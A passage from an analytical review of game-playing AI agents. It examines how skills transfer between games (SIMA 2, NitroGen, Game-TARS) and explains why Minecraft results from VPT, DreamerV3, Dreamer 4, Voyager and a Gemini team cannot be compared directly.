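
| Test | After imitation | After imitation and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

Bolton and colleagues call these losses minor, which understates the loss of a quarter of the mathematics score. They also found it crucial to mix ordinary Gemini training data into the gameplay data. Like VPT's KL penalty, this mixture preserves abilities that playing games would not exercise.

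The low scores of the original Gemini models may no longer be typical. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested current general-purpose models on short Minecraft tasks involving mining, crafting menus and combat. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 69% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 74% and Gemini 4 Argon 83%. The paper lists no gameplay data for these models, though the companies may have trained them on games or on using computers. Bolton and colleagues had concluded that language and vision pretraining doesn't produce competent action by itself. That conclusion now looks doubtful for short tasks in Minecraft, a game such models have detailed knowledge of.

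### SIMA 2 in worlds it had not seen

Bolton and colleagues kept Minecraft out of the gameplay training and used it as a test. They took 50 kinds of task from the *MineDojo* (2022) benchmark, such as harvesting coal or fighting a zombie, and ran each from 15 starting conditions. SIMA completed two of the 50 kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26.

This count isn't a success rate, because if one success in 15 attempts is enough, a task the agent can do only 5% of the time still has a 54% chance of counting. Gemini had also learned a lot about Minecraft from text and images, which gave the agent an advantage beyond its gameplay data.

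The second unseen game, ASKA, is a better test of how an agent performs with a weak prior. This Viking village game has been on sale only since June 2024, so Gemini had probably learned much less about it. In ASKA, SIMA could do little more than open the map or pick up something right beside it, while SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus. The researchers report that SIMA 2 beat SIMA by over 10% in both games, presumably meaning percentage points.

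Bolton and colleagues also recruited people who had played other video games but not Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, these players succeeded in about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparing these players with the agent, because people more often ran out of time, whereas the agent explored badly.

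### Practice without human demonstrations

SIMA 2 then practiced in ASKA without human recordings of the game. One Gemini model watched the game and proposed tasks that seemed achievable, and another watched video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as a success. The agent trained on its own scored attempts, and the researchers repeated the process several times.

At first, the agent earned successful scores on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. By the end, it scored above 50 on every task and averaged higher than experienced players. However, the same model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, and the agent was tested on tasks it had practiced. The scoring also penalizes unnecessary actions, which may have lowered the human players' scores.

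A more convincing result comes from a run in which the task-setting model chose what the agent practiced. The agent struggled with ASKA's crafting menu at first, but learned to use it after the task setter concentrated on that skill. It then built a shelter within an hour, though researchers told it, step by step, how to advance through the game. This is what one would expect from the theory of priors and rewards. Skills from other games let the agent succeed at some tasks in a new one, so the reward had successful behavior to strengthen.

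The agent also trained in Genie 3, a Google world model that generates playable, realistic scenes. It practiced finding things in city scenes, and its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes. These tasks mainly involved finding and reaching things.

### Imitating a thousand games

NVIDIA's *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) learned from far more games, but only by imitation. The researchers collected videos in which players display a picture of their gamepad with the pressed buttons lit up. A network read the actions off the picture, and in tests it got 96% of the button states right. They discarded stretches in which players did little, because their early models had learned to idle too much, as early VPT models had. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They also hid the gamepad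 picture during training so that the agent couldn't read the actions from it.

NitroGen takes a single frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions. It can't follow instructions or plan. To measure what it had learned from pretraining, Magne and colleagues left one game out, fine-tuned the agent on a limited amount of play from that game, and compared it with a network with the same architecture, trained on the same play from random weights. They did this for two games.

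| Held-out game | Measure | Gain over random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Roguelike seen from above | Average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Combat | 52% |
| 3D action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Navigation | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Tasks specific to the game | 5% |

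These gains are relative, so if the network with random weights completed 40% of a task, a gain of 52% would raise this to about 61%, and a gain of 5% to only 42%. Action role-playing games make up about 35% of the training hours, which probably explains why pretraining helped more in the second game. Even the largest of these gains is small compared with the one in Dreamer 4's experiments, where starting from a network that had learned Minecraft itself raised the iron pickaxe rate from 0.6% to 17%, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. NitroGen's 5% gain suggests that a general prior helps little with steps that only one game requires.

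*Game-TARS*, another multi-game agent, learned from both human play and reward. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports tests in 3D browser games that the agent had not trained on. In most of them, the agent came close to or beat the best of at least four people who were new to the game.

Liu and colleagues showed that the demonstrations can come from scripts instead of people. They had a language model write 41 small games in Roblox, a platform for user-made games, along with scripted players that could read each game's internal state. Scripted players also played Minecraft. They then trained a small pretrained model that reads images and text to imitate the scripts from the screen alone.

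Some of the games came in pairs, with the same scene but different instructions, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones. The imitator therefore couldn't succeed if it ignored the instruction, as the caption-conditioned VPT often did.

After training on 150 hours of scripted play, 27 of them in Minecraft, the agent succeeded in 69.6% of the short Minecraft tasks. *Game-TARS*, with about 22,000 hours of play, succeeded in 64.5%. In five Unreal Engine games it had never seen, the agent scored 0.64 on average, while an agent trained on 1,600 hours of human play scored 0.36. In Doom, which was new to both agents, *Game-TARS* scored 14.5 and the scripted-play agent 12.9. These results show that an agent can learn useful general habits without any human gameplay, though they don't prove that scripts teach better than people do, because the agents started from different pretrained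 models.

### Taking a Minecraft agent out of Minecraft

The studies so far moved agents between collections of games. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained an agent in Minecraft and tried it in DMLab (a set of simple 3D mazes and rooms), in Unreal Engine scenes, and on a real wheeled robot. The agent received an image showing its target from another viewpoint. The only adaptation was to map its movements and button presses onto the new controls.

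Before reinforcement learning, the agent did poorly in the new worlds even when the target was in plain view. After reinforcement learning in Minecraft, it could often find targets that were out of sight at the start. On the robot, reward training improved success at finding a ball by up to 41%. Reward training in one game helped this agent's skills transfer, whereas training on the diamond task seems to have made VPT's skills narrower. The difference may be that this agent was rewarded for reaching whatever target the image showed, rather than for obtaining a fixed list of items. The robot still bumped into obstacles and often failed when the target was farther away, which the researchers attribute to the real world looking different.

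Dreamer 4 provides a smaller test of transfer within Minecraft. The Nether, with its lava and red rock, and the End, with its yellow blocks and black towers, look very different from the Overworld, where players start. Hafner and colleagues trained a world model on video from all three dimensions but included the players' actions only for the Overworld. They had it predict 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, of play in the Nether and the End from the player's actions.

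This model closed 76% of the gap between a model trained without action labels and one trained with all of them on PSNR, which measures errors in individual pixels. It closed 80% on SSIM, which compares local structure such as edges and contrast. The model had evidently learned what the keys and mouse do in a way that carried over to places it had seen only in video without action labels. It still needed that video, since an earlier model that the researchers trained on Overworld video alone predicted the Nether poorly. The test also measures image prediction rather than play. All three dimensions share the same controls and physics, so transfer to a different game would be harder.

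### What carries over and what doesn't

Movement and interface habits transfer most reliably. NitroGen's gains in combat and navigation are the clearest measurement of this, and SIMA's results in Goat Simulator 3 also support it. SIMA 2 gives an example from The Gunk, a game new to the agent, in which the player cleans up slime with a suction tool. When the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" appeared on the screen, the agent inferred that it had to hold down the left mouse button.

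Visual features also transfer, but less well as the new world looks less like the old ones. When Abi Raad and colleagues replaced SIMA's pretrained vision networks with one trained from scratch, the agent did much worse overall, though the difference was statistically significant in only four of the seven environments. *MineDojo* reports that pretraining on YouTube videos helped an agent cope with new combinations of weather, lighting and terrain within Minecraft. The wheeled robot's failures and SIMA's poor results in Minecraft suggest that larger changes in appearance still cause trouble.

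SIMA 2 got its language understanding from the Gemini model. SIMA had learned its words only from annotated gameplay, so it could fail on unfamiliar instructions. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay data was entirely in English. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red one. These are selected examples without success rates, but the agent seems unlikely to have learned these abilities from the gameplay.

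Knowledge of a particular game's rules transfers least. Pretraining hardly helped NitroGen with game-specific tasks, and SIMA's specialists still outperformed agents new to the game on such tasks. *MineDojo* found the same limit inside Minecraft, where an agent that had learned 12 tasks struggled with tasks involving pigs and spider string because it had encountered neither. It adapted quickly with a little reward training, so what it had learned about hunting and gathering still saved it time.

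### How much depends on Minecraft's popularity

The human prior that VPT used would be hard to reproduce for most other games, because VPT's tests with less video suggested that quantity matters. VPT learned from 70,000 hours of Minecraft video, while NitroGen's 40,000 hours are spread over more than 1,000 games, only 15 of which have more than 1,000 hours each. NitroGen's numbers are low partly because it needed videos that show the player's gamepad.

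However, VPT relied on free, messy video, and better data can replace much of it. Dreamer 4's cloned agents made iron pickaxes after learning from about 2,500 hours of paid recordings, and Liu and colleagues needed only 27 hours of scripted Minecraft play for short tasks. A developer of an obscure game could pay players or write scripts instead of waiting for fans to post videos. The basic argument for a prior is that it makes the first rewarded event likely enough to learn from, and this doesn't depend on the game's popularity. Popularity mainly affects how much the prior costs to obtain.

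Written knowledge is harder to replace. It seems to matter less for brief tasks, because SIMA 2 improved on SIMA in ASKA as well as in Minecraft. But getting a diamond or killing the dragon requires knowing a long sequence of steps, and the multi-game studies offer almost no evidence about tasks like these. SIMA's instructions take a few seconds to carry out, NitroGen reacts to one frame at a time, and people told SIMA 2 how to advance through ASKA. Bolton and colleagues list very long tasks and short memory among SIMA 2's weaknesses.

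The success of language-model agents on Minecraft's longest tasks may owe a lot to how much people have written about the game. The four Gemini agents knew from the start that they had to go through the Nether to reach the dragon. In a new game with no guides, they would have had to discover a route like that by playing.

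## Why the headline results cannot be ranked directly

Researchers often compare the best-known Minecraft agents directly. In the DreamerV3 paper, for example, Hafner and colleagues write that VPT needed 720 GPUs for nine days to get diamonds, while their agent needed one GPU for the same time. This comparison isn't fair because the two agents played under different conditions. The table gives the conditions behind six systems' results. "Undisclosed" means that the developers haven't published the figure.

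| System | Human data | Reward | Interface | Changes to the game, or outside help | Time limit | Computation | Measure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 70,000 hours of web video, 1,962 hours of paid play | 15 kinds of item, many in several copies | Mouse and keyboard, 128 × 128 image | None to mining or crafting | 10 minutes, continues after death | 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs for 6 days, plus pretraining | Diamond in almost 20% of episodes, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
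| DreamerV3 | None | 12 items, once each | 25 actions, 64 × 64 image, exact inventory | One-action crafting, faster block breaking | 30 minutes or until death | 1 GPU for 8.9 days | Diamond in 10 of 10 training runs, 0.4% of episodes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of paid play | Predicted success at 20 tasks | Mouse and keyboard, 640 × 360 image | 25 prompts give the order of tasks | 60 minutes | World model of 2 billion weights | Diamond in 0.7% of episodes |
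| Voyager | GPT-4's training data, amount undisclosed | None during play | Programs, game state as text | Inventory kept after death, hand-written functions | 160 prompting iterations | Calls to GPT-4, no training | 63 kinds of item, diamond tool in 1 of 3 runs |
| Instruct-to-Act | No recorded play, but pretrained image and text networks | Milestones of the MineRL diamond task | Low-level actions, instructions from a language model | The MineRL task normally has one-action crafting | MineRL's, 15 minutes in the contests | Controller of 800 million weights | Average score of 11.7 |
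| Gemini 4 Argon team | Model's training data, amount undisclosed | None during play | Programs, game state as text | Easy difficulty | None | About $520 in model calls, training undisclosed | Dragon killed in one run |

### What counts as a success

VPT's diamond rate of almost 20% is about 29 times Dreamer 4's 0.7%, but VPT had 10 minutes per episode and Dreamer 4 had 60. If VPT started a new world every 10 minutes, it would find at least one diamond in about 74% of hours (1 − 0.8^6). With equal playing time, the gap is closer to a factor of 100. This factor still doesn't measure the value of practicing in the game, because the agents also differ in their human data, their rewards and the help they get during the test.

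DreamerV3's best-known figure, 100%, is the share of training runs that found at least one diamond. A caption in the paper says the agent discovers diamonds "reliably", which is true across runs but not across episodes. VPT's single run would also score 100% on this measure.

The dragon run is one success in one attempt, which is compatible with almost any success rate except a very low one. Even a set-up that worked only 5% of the time would have a one-in-20 chance of succeeding on the first try.

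Even the results for getting a diamond were not all measured under the same rules. The original MineRL environment ended the episode when the agent broke diamond ore. The diamond sometimes falls to the ground, so many episodes ended before the agent could pick it up and earn the reward. Hafner and colleagues removed this rule for DreamerV3. Scores from the original environment may therefore be too low.

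### Time, deaths and the clock

A longer time limit helps an agent, so the difference in limits favors Dreamer 4 over VPT. The best measurement of this effect comes from language-model agents. When Yi and colleagues gave DeepSeek v4.1 Flash two hours of game time instead of one in EviCraft, its diamond rate rose from 32% to 46%. The extra time helped little with later steps, as the agent still got obsidian in only 2% of runs and never reached the Nether.

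The rules about death differ as well. DreamerV3's episodes end when the character dies, VPT's character reappears without its items, and Voyager's reappears with them. This puts DreamerV3 at a disadvantage. The size of the effect is unknown for the learned agents, but the Gemini run shows it could be large. Its four agents each played for 27 hours, about 109 hours in total, and died 605 times, or once every 11 minutes per player. If the run had ended at the first death, it would have stopped long before the dragon.

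The game also pauses for some agents but not for others. In EviCraft, time stops while the language model thinks. The Gemini agents' server kept running, and Faldor and colleagues report that each player had a program running only about 40% of the time. The team's 27 hours therefore include a lot of reading and thinking, which makes the team look slow next to agents whose game pauses.

Faldor and colleagues also mention that human players take a median of 45 hours to finish Minecraft, according to the website HowLongToBeat, and that the speedrun record for a random world is under seven minutes. The team took less elapsed time than the median player but used more than twice as many hours of play in total.

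### Simplified controls

DreamerV3 has an advantage over VPT and Dreamer 4 because it can craft items with one action and break blocks faster. Neither the DreamerV3 paper nor the VPT paper tests the same agent under both sets of controls, but comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much the controls matter.

The DreamerV3 and VPT papers each include an agent that started from random weights. The first agent learned with PPO and the second with a related algorithm, phasic policy gradient, and both had an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01. In DreamerV3's version of the game, the PPO agent averaged about five of the 12 items after 100 million steps. In VPT's version, the other agent never learned to collect logs reliably, despite more than 100 times as much practice.

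The two agents also differed in other ways, including their networks, their reward lists, and the PPO agent's access to exact item counts. But the simplified controls probably explain most of why one agent failed at the first item while the other got five with a hundredth of the practice.

DreamerV3's environment also held the jump key down for 200 milliseconds, because a single step is too short to trigger a jump. People hold the key long enough by habit, and an agent trained to imitate human play would do the same.

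### Access to hidden blocks

Mineflayer gives programs data about blocks behind solid rock, so the code interface favors Voyager and the Gemini agents over agents that see only the screen. EviCraft measures this advantage and shows that it is large enough to change the ranking of models tested under different conditions. With line of sight only, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 14.8 to 18.0 points more than the three "Flash" models. But when Yi and colleagues gave the Flash models access to all the loaded terrain, each of them beat Kimi's line-of-sight score, by 14.2 to 23.4 points.

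The advantage of access to loaded terrain over line of sight probably applies to Voyager, although Yi and colleagues didn't test Voyager. Its tools search within 32 blocks, and when the researchers limited the loaded-terrain condition to that distance, it kept 98% of its advantage. The advantage was at least as large in a second, simpler agent design that made one tool call at a time.

But the size of the advantage depends on the model. The weakest of the six gained only 10 points, and the uncertainty range included zero. Knowing a diamond's location helps only an agent that can use that information. We therefore can't subtract a fixed number from the Gemini team's result to make it comparable with an agent that plays from the screen.

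Robotics researchers have run into the same problem. Yi and colleagues cite a navigation test in simulated buildings that agents essentially solved when they had a perfect GPS and compass. Most of the difficulty came back when researchers removed the GPS and compass.

### Computation, knowledge and reward

Comparing 720 GPUs with one GPU exaggerates the difference in computation. According to Baker and colleagues, the nine days on 720 GPUs were for the foundation model with half a billion weights. The agent that found diamonds started from a network with 248 million weights, trained for 15 passes over the video instead of 30. If computation is proportional to weights times passes, its pretraining took about a quarter as long, or 1,600 GPU-days. Reinforcement learning added 480 GPU-days, and the inverse dynamics model and the early-game cloning added about 160. VPT's total is about 250 times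 DreamerV3's 8.9 GPU-days. Some of VPT's GPUs were an older model than DreamerV3's, so the real gap is smaller still.

Including language models makes a cost comparison even less fair. The Gemini run used about 1.35 billion input tokens and 16 million output tokens, which cost about $520 at the introductory price and twice that at the standard price. These figures exclude training. Google hasn't disclosed how much computation it used to train Gemini 4 Argon, and it would be hard to decide what share to count toward the Minecraft run, since the company didn't train the model for Minecraft.

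The same is true of human data. VPT's video and Dreamer 4's recordings can be measured in hours, but nobody outside the companies that train language models knows how much text about Minecraft the models were trained on. The Gemini agents also had a web search tool. Faldor and colleagues report that none of the agents' programs made a network request or referred to a web source, so the agents probably relied on what the model had learned in training. This knowledge gives the language models an advantage on long tasks such as killing the dragon. EviCraft doesn't show how large the advantage is, because all six of its models were trained on text about the game.

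The reward lists favor VPT over DreamerV3, because VPT earned reward for extra logs, ore and ingots, while DreamerV3 earned it only for the first of each. No experiment measures the effect of this difference, though OpenAI's 2021 test with 107 items suggests that extra rewards can have a large effect.

Smaller differences could matter too. The DreamerV3 agents played Minecraft version 1.11.2, VPT's version was close to 1.16, and the Gemini team used 1.20.4. Version 1.18 made the world deeper and changed where diamonds are. The comparison between VPT and people is also inexact, because the contractors played at the default brightness, which was darker than the agent's, but saw a much sharper image. Either difference could affect who finds diamonds in a dark cave.

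### Tests under one protocol

EviCraft is the most careful common test of Minecraft agents discussed here. Yi and colleagues gave all six language models the same tools and worlds, and calculated the differences between models within each world before averaging, so that an easy world would not give one model an advantage.

Even within EviCraft, the ranking depends on the task. The three Flash models scored within 3.2 points of each other on the survival task with line of sight, but they found between 69 and 119 kinds of item when the task was to find as many as possible. EviCraft also can't be used to compare all six systems in the table, because it can't run Voyager unchanged and has no mouse and keyboard interface for agents like VPT.

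The tests of Instruct-to-Act cover more kinds of agent, but not under equal conditions. Tang and colleagues retrained DreamerV3 with the same observations and actions as Instruct-to-Act, so that comparison is fair. RT-2, a robot-control model, trained on demonstrations from a DreamerV3 agent and received information beyond the image. Voyager, DEPS and JARVIS-1 ran on the code their teams had released, so JARVIS-1's small lead over Instruct-to-Act doesn't show that JARVIS-1 plans better.

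Two of the projects discussed earlier ran narrower tests. *MineEvolve* compared three planning methods with the same controller and the same language models, and *GROW* compared agents on more than 800 short tasks. Neither includes an agent that learned from reward alone, so neither can show what human data contribute.

### Comparisons that hold up

Most of these problems disappear when one team changes one factor and keeps everything else the same. EviCraft's test of hidden blocks is the strongest example. Removing the line-of-sight rule closed nearly the whole gap for both DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash (96% for GLM), and each result comes from 50 runs.

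The comparison of Dreamer 4 with and without imagination training is also sound. Hafner and colleagues tested each agent for 1,000 episodes, and the gain in iron pickaxes they report is far too large to come from chance differences between episodes. Another training run might still have given a different result.

In VPT, the gap between the agent that started from random weights and those that started from human play is reliable for the first items, but the gap between the two agents that started from human play is based on one training run each. DreamerV3's lead over the three other algorithms is reliable as a result about learning from a fixed amount of play, but it doesn't show the effect of human data, which none of the four had.

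Tang and colleagues' test with random strings as labels is well designed, and its largest gap, between random strings and meaningful labels, is probably real even without error margins. Voyager's test without its skill library supports only the claim that the library saves time. The dragon run has no comparison, so it can't show which part of the set-up mattered.

### Missing runs that would separate the causes

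With the human controls, DreamerV3 would probably fail at the first log, for the same reason as VPT's random agent. Undoing the simplifications one at a time, starting with normal block breaking and then adding the crafting menus, would be more informative. It would show which simplifications DreamerV3 needs. MIT's Mirror doesn't answer this question, because its planner learned from human video.

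VPT could be tested with simplified controls. One-action crafting doesn't fit a cloned agent well, since no player in the videos ever did it. Faster block breaking is easier to test because the keys stay the same. If VPT's randomly initialized agent then reached iron tools, human play would mainly have helped the agent in the original experiment get past the first few steps. If the agent pretrained on human play stayed far ahead, human play would have contributed something more, perhaps the habit of digging for diamonds.

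Both agents would probably fail if they earned a reward only for the diamond, so that test would reveal little. One could instead remove the milestone rewards one by one and record the longest stretch without reward over which each agent can still learn. A human prior should lengthen that stretch, because a cloned agent keeps acting sensibly when no reward is near.

EviCraft would suit the test proposed earlier, which compares one language model before and after reinforcement learning, because any program can connect to it and the worlds stay the same. Some developers of open-weight models publish a version from before this later training. When Yi and colleagues doubled the time limit, EviCraft results differed by 7.4 points, so the benchmark should be sensitive enough to show whether the later training substantially changes how far the agent gets.
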